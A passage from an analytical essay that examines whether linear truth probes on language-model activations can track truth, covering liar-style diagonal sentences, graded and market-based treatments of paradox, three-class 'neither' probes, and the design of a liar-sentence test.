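An arithmetical version of D also exists. A probe with fixed weights is a calculation, so arithmetic can express "the probe's score for the sentence with code x is below 0.5", and the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own score is below 0.5. But that sentence would have to spell out the model's billions of weights, which would make it too long for the model to process. In English, we can name the probe instead. Jansma points out that a language only needs to be able to name the model and the probe and describe what they do.

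### How far the argument reaches

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Jansma, but the argument isn't specific to linear probes. It requires only that the probe take in a sentence and output "true" or "false", so it doesn't depend on activations, layers or linearity. Jansma acknowledges that a non-linear classifier would do just as badly. The same argument would show that truth isn't the output of a neural network or the majority vote of a committee, so the title, *Truth is not a direction*, describes the conclusion too narrowly.

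The same argument applies to a person's answers. Suppose Maria judges sentences by pressing a green button for true or a red one for false, and she is shown the sentence "Maria presses the red button for this sentence." Either button gives the wrong answer, because pressing red makes the sentence true and pressing green makes it false. We wouldn't conclude from this that Maria's answers about geography track something other than truth. If the liar argument showed that probes don't read out truth on ordinary sentences, it would also show that Maria's answers to those sentences don't track truth.

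Every probe must make at least one error, but a probe that was right about 9,999 facts and wrong about D would still be 99.99% accurate on the full set. Adding a true clause to D produces another error, as in "This probe scores this sentence as false, and Paris is in France." Because the second half is true, the whole sentence is true exactly when the first half is, so the probe will be wrong about it. If we change France to Poland, the sentence is false whatever the probe does, and the probe can get it right by giving it a low score. There is no limit to the number of errors we can produce this way, but they are all on sentences about the probe, and some sentences about the probe, like the one with Poland, don't force an error.

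Retraining moves the error to a new sentence. Suppose version 1 of a probe scores "Version 1 scores this sentence as false" at 0.31, which counts as false. The sentence is therefore true, so we label it true, add it to the training set and train version 2, which scores it 0.9. Version 2 classifies that sentence correctly but misclassifies its own diagonal sentence, "Version 2 scores this sentence as false." Similarly, a richer language can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. Using several probes doesn't help, because any rule that combines their scores into a verdict is another classifier with its own diagonal sentence.

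The diagonal argument applies even to a probe that only has to handle finitely many sentences, but Alan Turing's halting theorem does not. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A probe is a program, so it can't be right about every sentence of the form "Program P eventually stops", and these sentences needn't mention the probe. But a language model accepts text only up to some maximum length, so it can process only finitely many of them. Some lookup table contains all the right answers for those, even if nobody can find it. If a lookup table is the probe, though, D is a sentence about that table, and the table has the wrong entry for it.

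Restricting the probe to sentences that aren't about the probe removes the problem. As far as the liar argument goes, a probe could be right about every sentence in Marks and Tegmark's city datasets, or about every sentence of chemistry. It is harder to enforce the restriction by checking the wording. "The probe scores the last sentence on page 12 as false" is harmless on page 3, but it is a diagonal sentence if it happens to be the last sentence on page 12. Two sentences can also form a loop:

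A: "The probe scores B as true."

B: "The probe scores A as false."

If the probe is right about both sentences, it scores A as true exactly when it scores B as true, and it scores B as true exactly when it scores A as false. It would then score A as true exactly when it scores A as false, which is impossible. The probe must therefore be wrong about at least one of them, even though neither sentence refers to itself.

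### Letting the probe abstain

A probe can abstain on some sentences. Suppose it scores a sentence as true above 0.8 and as false below 0.2, and abstains in between. If D scores 0.5, the probe hasn't scored it as false, so D is false, but the probe made no error because it abstained.

A probe that abstains can therefore avoid every error, most simply by abstaining on every sentence. But any probe that never errs must leave at least one true sentence without a verdict. An example is the sentence N: "This probe does not score this sentence as true." If the probe scores N as true, N is false, and if it scores N as false, N is true. It can avoid an error only by abstaining, and then N is true because the probe hasn't scored it as true. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem has the same form. Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if a given set of axioms doesn't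 prove it. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove the sentence, so it is true.

This escape works only if abstaining makes no claim about the sentence. If the probe instead has a third label, "neither true nor false", and gives it to N, the label is wrong, because N is true. Yanofsky describes the equivalent problem for people who solve the liar paradox by calling the liar sentence meaningless. His example is a sentence he calls the strong liar, which says of itself that it is false or meaningless. If it is meaningless, what it says is correct, so it is true.

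Jansma accepts that probes are useful, and compares the situation to mathematics, where mathematicians have continued working without much trouble since Gödel and Tarski. He gives two reasons for attacking an idea he finds absurd. Many people already let AI systems decide what is true, and some researchers think that as models improve, their representations converge on one that matches the true state of the world. If these researchers are right, one might expect a universal truth direction to appear.

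I don't think the argument weakens either view much. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice is at risk from its mistakes about medicine, and the diagonal argument doesn't predict any. Even if models could converge on accurate representations of every fact in physics and geography, a probe on them would still be wrong about D. The argument refutes the claim that this direction would be right about every sentence, but people who believe in convergence could give up that claim and keep most of what they care about.

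The prime minister example is a more practical objection to the truth reading because it concerns sentences that people want to check. The liar argument also shows that better information can't completely fix the problem. Even if a model's training data included every fact up to the present second, a probe on that model would have its own diagonal sentence.

### A sentence about what the model represents

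We can test whether the representation reading faces the same difficulty by asking what a probe that correctly reads the model's representations would output for sentence R: "The model represents this sentence as false."

| The model represents R as | R is | The model is | A correct reader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | wrong | "represented as false" |
| true | false | wrong | "represented as true" |
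| neither | false | undecided | "neither" |

No row contains a contradiction. R guarantees that the model won't be right, just as D guarantees that the probe will be wrong. But the reader is meant to report how the model represents R, and that report can be correct even when the model is mistaken.

D poses no problem for a probe that correctly reads how the model represents a sentence, for the same reason. Suppose the model represents D as false and the probe reads this correctly, giving a score of 0.31. D is then true, so the score is wrong as a fact check. It is still a correct reading of the model, like the low score for the chatbot's claim about the parcel.

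A sentence would contradict a probe that reads out what the model represents only if the model represented the sentence as true exactly when the probe reported that it didn't. No one can guarantee this just by writing a sentence. D's meaning and the probe's score determine whether D is true, but not how the model represents D. That depends on the model's weights, and the model may represent D in any way, whether or not D is true.

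Someone could try to defeat the reader by building a model that runs a copy of it on the model's own activations, then treats a sentence as false if the reader classifies it as true, and as true if the reader classifies it as false. If we define what a model represents by what it does, the reader would be wrong about this model. Yanofsky derives a general result of this kind, Rice's theorem, from the same scheme as the liar paradox. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. So if what a program represents depends only on what it computes, no single algorithm can read it correctly from every possible program. A truth probe only has to work on the model it was fitted to, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out.

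Probes that track a proxy for truth, such as common belief or likelihood, pass the same test. Take the sentence "Most people believe that this sentence is false." If most people do believe that, the sentence is true and they are wrong, but a probe that tracks common belief can still report their belief correctly. A probe that tracks likelihood can also give the right score to "The model assigns this sentence a low likelihood." The liar argument is a problem only for probes that are supposed to track truth itself, so it is not evidence that a probe reads the model's representation rather than a proxy.

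Herrmann and Levinstein call it a live hypothesis that language models represent whether certain sentences are true, much as they represent colours and directions in space. The liar argument neither proves this hypothesis nor rules it out, so experiments have to settle it.

### Giving the liar a value of one half

So far, every verdict has been "true", "false" or nothing. But probes output numbers between 0 and 1, so perhaps a liar sentence could have a value in the middle. Jansma considers this and rejects it as a general solution.

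On this approach, sentences have degrees of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and if a sentence has the value v, its negation has the value 1 − v. Let x be the value of "This sentence is not true." The sentence is its own negation, so

x = 1 − x

and therefore x = 1/2. A value that a function leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. On the two values 0 and 1, negation has no fixed point, because it turns each into the other, and this is why the liar has no consistent value. With all the numbers in between available, it has exactly one.

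The truth-teller gives x = x, which every value satisfies. Degrees of truth therefore don't help to decide its value.

Yanofsky shows how general the difficulty with two values is. The argument uses a table with the same list of phrases along its rows and columns. Each cell holds the truth value of the sentence formed by applying the column's phrase to the row's phrase, as in "'long' is long". On the diagonal, each phrase is applied to itself. If a rule that changes every truth value is applied down the diagonal, the new list differs from the first column in the first row, from the second column in the second row, and so on, so it can't match any column. If the language does have a phrase that expresses the new list, then the rule must leave at least one value unchanged, which is called a fixed point. A language that can describe its own truth values therefore needs a set of values on which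 every expressible rule has a fixed point.

Every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, a value x where f(x) = x. The difference f(x) − x can't be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1, and because f is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere in the interval. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to functions that take and return several values, so it also covers sentences that refer to one another.

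Continuity is essential, and ordinary English sentences can break it. Jansma's example is "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5." If its value is x, what it says is completely true when x is below 0.5 and completely false otherwise:

f(x) = 1 if x < 0.5, and f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 0.5

If x is 0 or 0.31, the sentence should have the value 1. If x is 0.5 or 1, it should have the value 0. No value works, because f jumps from 1 to 0 where it would have had to equal x.

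A vaguer sentence would have a value. Suppose "This sentence has a value of roughly less than 0.5" is completely true if its value is at most 0.49 and completely false if its value is at least 0.51, with its degree of truth falling in a straight line between them. A value of 0.5 then makes the sentence true to degree 0.5, so 0.5 is the fixed point. But this solution works only if the language cannot also express the precise sentence. That is a serious problem for a theory of probes, since anyone who runs a probe can see whether the score is below 0.5 and say so in English.

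An ordinary probe computes σ(w·h + b) from an activation. It doesn't solve the equation x = 1 − x, because it never adjusts its score to agree with what the sentence says. A score of 0.5 for the liar would only mean that its activation lies on the probe's decision boundary. Jansma makes the general point that a probe doesn't implement a theory of graded truth merely because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

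CCS, which fits a probe without labels, comes closest to building in the negation rule, through its consistency loss. If a liar sentence and its negation both scored 0.5, the consistency loss would be zero, but the confidence loss would be 0.5² = 0.25, the highest possible for two scores that add up to 1. Training therefore pushes the probe away from 0.5, the only value the graded theory allows for the liar sentence.

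### How a market prices paradoxical sentences

A more successful approach treats the number as the probability that the sentence is true, instead of a degree of truth. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues used probabilities to get round many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities should exist but not how to compute it, as Yudkowsky notes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

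*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that a computer could run in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out false. The procedure must set prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, for example, a trader could buy a share a day and make 50 cents on each one.

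Garrabrant and colleagues then write a new paradoxical sentence for each day n. It says that its own price on day n is below some level p, such as 80 cents. They prove that the price approaches p as the days go by:

price of the day's sentence → p as n → ∞

If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who bought a share makes 40 cents. If the price is 95 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sold a share keeps the 95 cents. A trader could profit repeatedly if the prices kept missing 80 cents by a clear margin, so the prices have to converge to 80 cents.

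The prices can't settle predictably on one side of 80 cents either. If the price were just below 80 cents every day, every sentence would be true, and a trader who noticed could keep paying 80 cents for shares worth $1. The price has to be so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and it appears to have an 80% chance of falling below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

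If p is 0.5, the sentence is true exactly when the logical inductor assigns it a probability below 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, relates this to the unexpected hanging, a paradox in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day when he doesn't expect it.

The graded theory needs continuity, so it has to exclude sentences with a sharp cut-off. A logical inductor allows them, and each one has a definite truth value once the day's price is fixed. Its continuity requirement applies to the traders, whose orders must change smoothly with the price. A trader who bought below 80 cents and sold at 80 cents or above would switch suddenly, and there might be no price at which trading settled down. When the orders change smoothly, there is a price at which each trader stops buying, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees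 that suitable prices exist for all sentences together.

As a result, a logical inductor's information about its own prices is slightly imprecise. Suppose a sentence says that its own future price will be below 0.5. Given that the price will be exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, since the sentence would then be false. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns it a probability of about 0.5.

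None of this refutes Jansma. If we call a sentence true when its price is at least 50 cents and false otherwise, the day's sentence with p = 0.5 is a diagonal sentence for our verdicts. At 49.99 cents we call it false although it is true, and at 50.01 cents we call it true although it is false. Our verdicts are wrong every day, even though the prices are as good as they can be.

We can check that last claim with a common measure of error, the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If a diagonal sentence has a score x below 0.5, it is true, and the error is (1 − x)², which is more than 0.25. If x is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the error is x², which is at least 0.25. The error is smallest at a score of 0.5 and much larger at a confident score, such as about 0.90 at 0.95. A careful reasoner will still give the wrong verdict on its own diagonal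 sentence, but it can reduce its error by not being confident.

A truth probe has no such mechanism. A logical inductor is tested on an endless series of paradoxical sentences, and its traders exploit every pattern in its mistakes. A probe's weights stay fixed after training, and its training set normally contains no sentences about the probe. Someone could imitate the market by repeatedly training a probe on its own diagonal sentence, relabeling the sentence after each small update. A score below 0.5 would make the sentence true, so training would push the score up, while a score above 0.5 would make it false, so training would push the score down. With small enough updates, the score should eventually hover around 0.5, but the verdict would still be wrong after every update.

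## Adding a class for sentences that are neither true nor false

A probe with two classes has to classify every input as true or false, even a liar sentence or a string of random letters. Some researchers have therefore added a third class for sentences that are neither. They have trained it mostly on sentences about invented cities, drugs and words, so a high score for this class may only mean that the names were not in the model's training data.

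### What a score near 0.5 can mean

Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for the strength of the model's evidence for a sentence and the second for the strength of its evidence against. True training sentences average (4, 1) and false ones average (1, 4). A difference-in-means probe then has the direction (3, −3), and placing the boundary halfway between the averages makes b zero.

| Input | Activation | w·h + b | Score |
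|---|---|---|---|
| A typical true sentence | (4, 1) | 9 | 0.9999 |
| A typical false sentence | (1, 4) | −9 | 0.0001 |
| Conflict: strong evidence both ways | (4, 4) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ignorance: little evidence either way | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlike anything in the training set | (−9, −9) | 0 | 0.5 |

Any of the last three rows could describe a liar sentence. A model that followed the reasoning would have evidence for both answers, which is conflict. A model that didn't follow it might have no evidence, or the odd wording might produce an activation unlike those the probe was fitted on. The probe gives the same score in all three cases, and none of them involves solving x = 1 − x to get one half.

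Unusual inputs can also land far from the boundary. If the last activation were (−9, −10) instead, w·h + b would be −27 + 30 = 3 and the score would be 0.95. A liar sentence could get a confident score in this way without the model representing it as true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also point out that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate sentences of this kind. The sigmoid doesn't distinguish these cases, because it only converts a distance from the boundary into a number between 0 and 1. That number is a probability only if it matches how often the sentences are true, so that, for example, about 70% of the sentences that score 0.7 are true.

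### How a three-class probe works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose an alternative called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). It applies three linear classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", to the activations over all the tokens of a sentence instead of only the last.

They look at all the tokens because the useful one may not be the last. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" has a truth value, and a probe on the full stop assumes that the model has carried the information forward to that token. In multiple-instance learning, each label applies to a whole bag of activations, and here a bag contains one activation for each token in a sentence. When the classifier for "true" is trained, the bag for a true sentence is positive, so at least one of its tokens should count as true, though the label doesn't identify which. The bags for all other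 sentences are negative, so none of their tokens should count as true.

Training has three stages. The first uses the bags to fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups. The classifier is fitted to separate the most informative tokens of the positive bags from everything else. The second stage scores every token in the positive bags and labels each one. A token is labeled positive only if it scores in the top fraction η and belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". With η = 0.1 and 20,000 tokens, at most 2,000 would be labeled positive. The third stage ignores the bags and fits an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens with their new labels.

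The same procedure gives the classifiers for "false" and "neither". To combine the three, sAwMIL rescales each raw score to a number z and converts these into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

If the three values are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.67 for "true", 0.09 for "false" and 0.24 for "neither".

The last component, conformal prediction, lets the probe abstain. It uses labelled sentences held out from training. A simple version uses a cut-off that the correct label's probability reaches for 90% of those sentences. For a new sentence, the probe then returns every label that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3, the probabilities above give only "true". Probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 would give both "true" and "neither", which signals uncertainty. If the cut-off is higher, no label may reach it, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad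 interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual for any class.

The set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability, but this guarantee assumes that new sentences come from the same source as the ones used to set the cut-off. If those sentences were all about cities, the guarantee doesn't cover "This sentence is false."

### Results on 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words, each with and without "not".

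For comparison, they added conformal prediction to three two-class probes, including Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probe and the one by Bürger and colleagues. A sentence counted as "neither" if the predicted set contained both "true" and "false" or was empty. These probes still often confidently classified sentences that were neither true nor false as one or the other, so abstaining near the boundary was a poor substitute for a third class. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

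When both used only the last token, an ordinary three-class support vector machine did about as well as sAwMIL. This suggests that much of the improvement came from adding the third class. sAwMIL's more elaborate training also helped it stay accurate when it used every token and transfer better to datasets it hadn't been trained on.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use the "true" direction. They pushed the activation just before the final word forwards or backwards along it and measured how this changed the log probability of the correct word and of a random word of the same length. Suppose a push one way raises the correct word's log probability by 0.5 and a push the other way lowers it by 0.5, while the random word's changes by only 0.1 each way. The effect specific to the correct word is then 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. After they divided such effects by the remaining variation,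 the average was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 0.16 for difference in means. So sAwMIL's direction influences the output, but Bürger and colleagues' direction does so about as much.

They draw two larger conclusions. One is that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. They argue that if both lay on a single axis, the directions of the "true" and "false" classifiers would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. The measured directions were less opposed than that, particularly for sAwMIL. By one measure, the two sAwMIL directions effectively spanned 1.93 dimensions, where exact opposites would span 1 and the maximum is 2.

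But the way the classifiers are trained could produce some of this asymmetry. Suppose that a model has a single truth axis, with true sentences at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and that sentences with unfamiliar names lie at (0, 1). The support vector machine for "true" separates (1, 0) from the other two points, and the direction with the widest margin is (1, −1). For "false", it is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this model, because each classifier must also exclude the third group and so tilts away from it. Showing that the asymmetry belongs to the model would require ruling this out, for instance by checking how the directions change when the "neither" sentences are left out.

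The other conclusion is that models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood. The accuracy of the three-class probes supports this, but what the signal means depends on which sentences served as examples of "neither".

### The "neither" sentences were not liars

A typical sentence in this class is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Neither place exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented the names with a program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names. They then checked the results against databases and web searches, which reduced 500 invented cities to 219. The names look plausible, but a model can't have learned anything about the places.

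That fits their definition, under which a sentence is "neither" if what the model learned in training doesn't sufficiently support either the sentence or its negation. The label therefore describes a particular model's ignorance. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would be "neither" for a model that had never encountered Bissau, although the sentence is false. The sentence about Staakess is arguably false too, since there is no such city.

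Liar sentences differ in both respects. Nothing a model could learn would give "This sentence is false" a consistent truth value, but the sentence is common in writing about logic. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad restricted all their sentences to simple relations between two things, and none of the "neither" sentences referred to itself. They acknowledge that their invented sentences are stand-ins for missing knowledge and need further validation.

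A "neither" class might generalize badly, as the plane from the start of the section shows. A difference-in-means classifier fitted to separate ignorance, at (1, 1), from the true and false sentences, which together average (2.5, 2.5), has direction (−1.5, −1.5) and b = 5.25. It gives ignorance a score of 0.90, but conflict, at (4, 4), only 0.001. The unusual input at (−9, −9) gets a score of almost exactly 1. If a liar sentence produces conflict, this classifier would give it a score near 0 for "neither". If the sentence merely has an unusual activation, it could get the highest score of all, even if the model doesn't represent it as lacking a truth value.

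### How relabelling moves the boundary

If a model had one representation for sentences without a truth value, its activations for sentences about invented cities and about fictional ones should have something in common. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They took the true, false and invented sentences from the sAwMIL datasets and added fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They treated both invented and fictional sentences as neither true nor false in the real world, but Bikini Bottom, unlike the invented cities, probably appears in a model's training data.

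The invented sentences had activations close to those of ordinary true and false sentences. The activations of the fictional sentences were clearly separate from these in 14 of the 16 models, but close to them in the two versions of Gemma-2-9B. This is evidence against a single region for "neither", but the invented and fictional sentences could still share a direction. Dies and colleagues compared activations across all dimensions, so larger differences in style or subject could hide a small feature that both kinds share.

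They then tested how much a probe's boundary depends on how the "neither" sentences are labelled. They trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true sentences from everything else, then retrained it on the same activations with one kind of "neither" sentence relabelled as true. The table gives the share of actually true sentences, held out from training, that the first probe accepted and the retrained probe rejected, across all 16 models. As a control, they also relabelled random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations.

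| Dataset | Invented sentences relabelled | Fictional sentences relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Drug uses | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The 32.7% is a share of all the true test sentences about words. The first probe had classified only about 70% of them as true, so retraining reversed nearly half of its correct classifications. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity determines stability, because unfamiliar content shifts the boundary most.

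The figures for cities hardly support this, since random vectors had almost the same effect as invented cities. The difference is much larger for word definitions, but the groups also differed in size. The full dataset has about 3,500 invented sentences about words, 2,450 fictional ones and 2,470 true ones. Relabelling the invented sentences as true therefore made the actually true sentences a minority of the "true" class.

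The type of probe matters too. With a difference-in-means probe, the order reversed, and fictional sentences caused the most rejections in all three datasets. Dies and colleagues explain that this probe depends on the average of each class, which shifts a lot when a distant group of sentences changes class. They regard this as a fault of the probe and prefer sAwMIL. They may be right, but the size of the shift still depends on both the probe and the sentences, so a large shift doesn't by itself show that the model has given up beliefs.

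They found the same order without a probe. When they put 100 invented sentences before questions about true city sentences, the models stopped calling 36.3% of the true sentences true, compared with 26.1% when the added sentences were fictional. The figures were 27.1% and 24.6% for drugs, and 21.4% and 18.4% for words. They ran no matching control with 100 irrelevant sentences, so the longer prompt could have caused some of these changes.

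### Contradictions and paradoxes

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, included actual paradoxes. He recorded activations from Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, on 85 statements from 17 cases in logic and philosophy. The cases included "This sentence is false", the impossible village barber, and a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had one original statement, three rewordings, and a control, which was a similar statement without the problem. The control for the square circle was "A square is drawn inside a circle."

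The model was prompted to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The last label was for open questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. The model gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 statements. It labelled 31 of the 32 paradoxes correctly, but it also labelled 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls as paradoxical, so its answers on liar sentences are hard to interpret.

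Lee then trained logistic regression probes to separate coherent statements from all the others, using the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. Since 68 of the statements weren't coherent, a probe that labeled every statement "not coherent" would be 80% accurate. Lee therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would be 0.5 for such a probe. He kept all five versions of a case together when he divided the data, so a probe was never tested on one wording of the liar after training on another.

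Balanced accuracy was 0.50 before the first layer, reached 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier that used only the prompt's length reached 0.54, and classifiers based on the prompt's words or letter sequences did no better than 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within each case to estimate the probability of getting such a result by chance, which was 0.018 after correcting for the 35 depths he had tried.

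These controls make wording an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what the probe detects. Separate probes predicted the model's own answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at layer 17, though only 12 of the 85 answers were "coherent". Since the model had been prompted to give a classification, the activations near the peak may partly encode the answer it was about to give.

Even a probe that classified this dataset perfectly wouldn't identify sentences without a truth value, because the 24 contradictions are false, and so is the claim that the barber exists. Every coherent statement was also a control, so the label coincided with the statement's role in the experiment. The liar's control, "The previous sentence is false", is coherent only if there is a suitable sentence before it.

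Lee warns that "decodability is not identity", meaning that a direction can predict a label without being the concept the label names. Predicting the label also doesn't show that the model uses the information. He applies the same caution to individual features. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, he found one feature that was active on 9% of the paradoxes (about three of 32) and on no other statements, but he doesn't claim to have found "paradox neurons".

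### No truth value or unfamiliarity

The third signal in sAwMIL could mark the absence of a truth value or just unfamiliar names. The evidence favours unfamiliarity, or at least ignorance, because invented names distinguished the "neither" sentences in training. The separation between invented and fictional cities also supports this reading. If the activations mainly reflected whether a sentence has a truth value in the real world, sentences about the two kinds of city should have been closer together.

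*Shades of Zero* (2025) describes events that begin the same way but end differently, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. It classifies these as probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable, respectively. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled for familiarity by using sentences of this kind, which occur about equally often in ordinary text across the four categories. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between matching activations to get a direction, then tested it on other datasets.

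In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions distinguished the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." Models can therefore represent something about whether a sentence makes sense beyond how common it is. Unlike sentences about cakes inside sighs, though, liar sentences have nothing wrong with the way their words combine.

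*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment* separates two similar ideas for questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no answer, such as what a number divided by zero is, from questions whose answer exists but doesn't appear in the text provided. The same distinction for statements leads to a control that varies familiarity and truth value independently:

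| Sentence | Familiar | Truth value | Score if the signal marks no truth value | Score if it marks unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | true | low | low |
| If all zorvils are blenks and Pim is a zorvil, Pim is a blenk. | no | true | low | high |
| This sentence is false. | yes | none | high | low |
| This sentence, which mentions Staakess, is not true. | no | none | high | high |

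The explanations predict opposite scores for the two middle rows, so the results for those rows decide between them. The sentence about zorvils is true by logic alone, so a model can determine that it is true without any information about zorvils. Researchers could use perplexity to check how familiar the sentences are to the model. Perplexity should be clearly higher for the sentences with invented words.

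A low "neither" score on the familiar liar would show that the signal doesn't mark every sentence without a truth value. It wouldn't show that the model represents the liar as true or false, since a classifier trained on cases where the model doesn't know the answer can also give a low score to cases where it has conflicting indications. To find a more general signal, researchers would have to train the third class on sentences that lack a truth value for several reasons, then test it on sentences that lack one for a reason left out of training.

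## Running the liar-sentence test

Jansma seems to be the only researcher to have published a trial of a truth probe on sentences about that same probe. The trial was a small demonstration in a blog post, and several explanations fit its result. A larger trial could distinguish between these explanations, mainly by using better control sentences and measuring separately how the model evaluates each sentence.

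### Jansma's trial

Jansma, a scientist who studies complex systems and AI, published the post on 10 July 2026. He ran Qwen3.5-4B on 120 labelled sentences and computed a difference-in-means direction, d, which reduces each sentence to a single number, d·h, its position along the direction. He then fitted logistic regression to that number:

score = σ(a(d·h) + c)

Logistic regression fit only the slope a and the constant c. As long as a is positive, neither changes how the probe ranks the sentences, so the AUC of 0.98 on 36 held-out sentences depends only on the direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 34 of the 36 correctly (94%). Both errors were on arithmetic sentences, including "five times seven is thirty-five".

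With only 36 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 82% to 98%. A probe with a true accuracy of 82% on such sentences would get at least 34 of 36 right about 3% of the time. The interval applies only to sentences like these 36, not to sentences about probes.

The diagonal sentence in the post is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Jansma reports that scores on such sentences were "all over the place", but he doesn't list the scores or give the layer and token he used. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", and he concludes that self-reference alone doesn't explain the erratic scores.

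That control differs too much from the diagonal sentence to be very informative. It doesn't mention a probe or a score, or end in a word in capitals. It is also true, so a probe that scored every short self-referential sentence as true would pass. Closer controls would be "The truth probe's score for this sentence is a number", which is true, and the same sentence with "a vegetable" in place of "a number", which is false. If the probe failed on those, the problem would be the unusual vocabulary.

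A second probe on the same model provides another control. "Probe A scores this sentence as false" is a diagonal sentence for probe A, but for probe B it is an ordinary claim about another program. Both probes read the same activation, and nothing in the model depends on which program people call "probe A". If B's scores on these sentences are as erratic as A's, the scatter has nothing to do with a probe scoring a sentence about itself. (B will often be wrong too. If both probes score the sentence at about 0.3, it is true and both have classified it as false, although logic forces only A's error.)

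A steep slope could also make the scores look more erratic than the activations are. Suppose two diagonal sentences lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each 0.1 from it along d. They score 0.55 and 0.45 with a slope of 2, but 0.99 and 0.01 with a slope of 50. Logistic regression tends to fit a steep slope when the training sentences separate cleanly, as they probably did here, so small differences could have produced widely scattered scores. The positions along d would show whether this happened.

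The two arithmetic errors also suggest that Jansma's layer may have been too early. In at least one other model, sums become decodable in later layers than simple facts do. If the layer was too early for five times seven, it may also have been too early for a sentence that takes some reasoning to evaluate.

The model's size could also affect the result. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Marks suggests that small models mainly represent surface features of a text. A model with 4 billion parameters is small, though one from 2026 may represent more than an older model of the same size.

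Jansma calls the trial a toy example, meant only to show that someone can carry out the diagonal attack in practice. It does show that, but we can't use it to determine what the probe reads.

### Choosing the sentences

A stronger test needs sentences that differ from liar sentences only in the property being studied, so most of the examples below share the same opening.

| Type | Example | Truth value |
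|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | Lima is in Peru. | true |
| Ordinary, false | Lima is in Norway. | false |
| Harmless self-reference, true | This sentence is in English. | true |
| Harmless self-reference, false | This sentence is in Danish. | false |
| Liar | This sentence is false. | neither value is consistent |
| Truth-teller | This sentence is true. | both values are consistent |
| Diagonal | Probe A scores this sentence as false. | depends on probe A's score |
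| Mirror | Probe A scores this sentence as true. | depends on probe A's score |
| Contradiction | This sentence is in English and is not in English. | false |
| Nonsense | This sentence is lightly boiled. | false or none, depending on one's theory |

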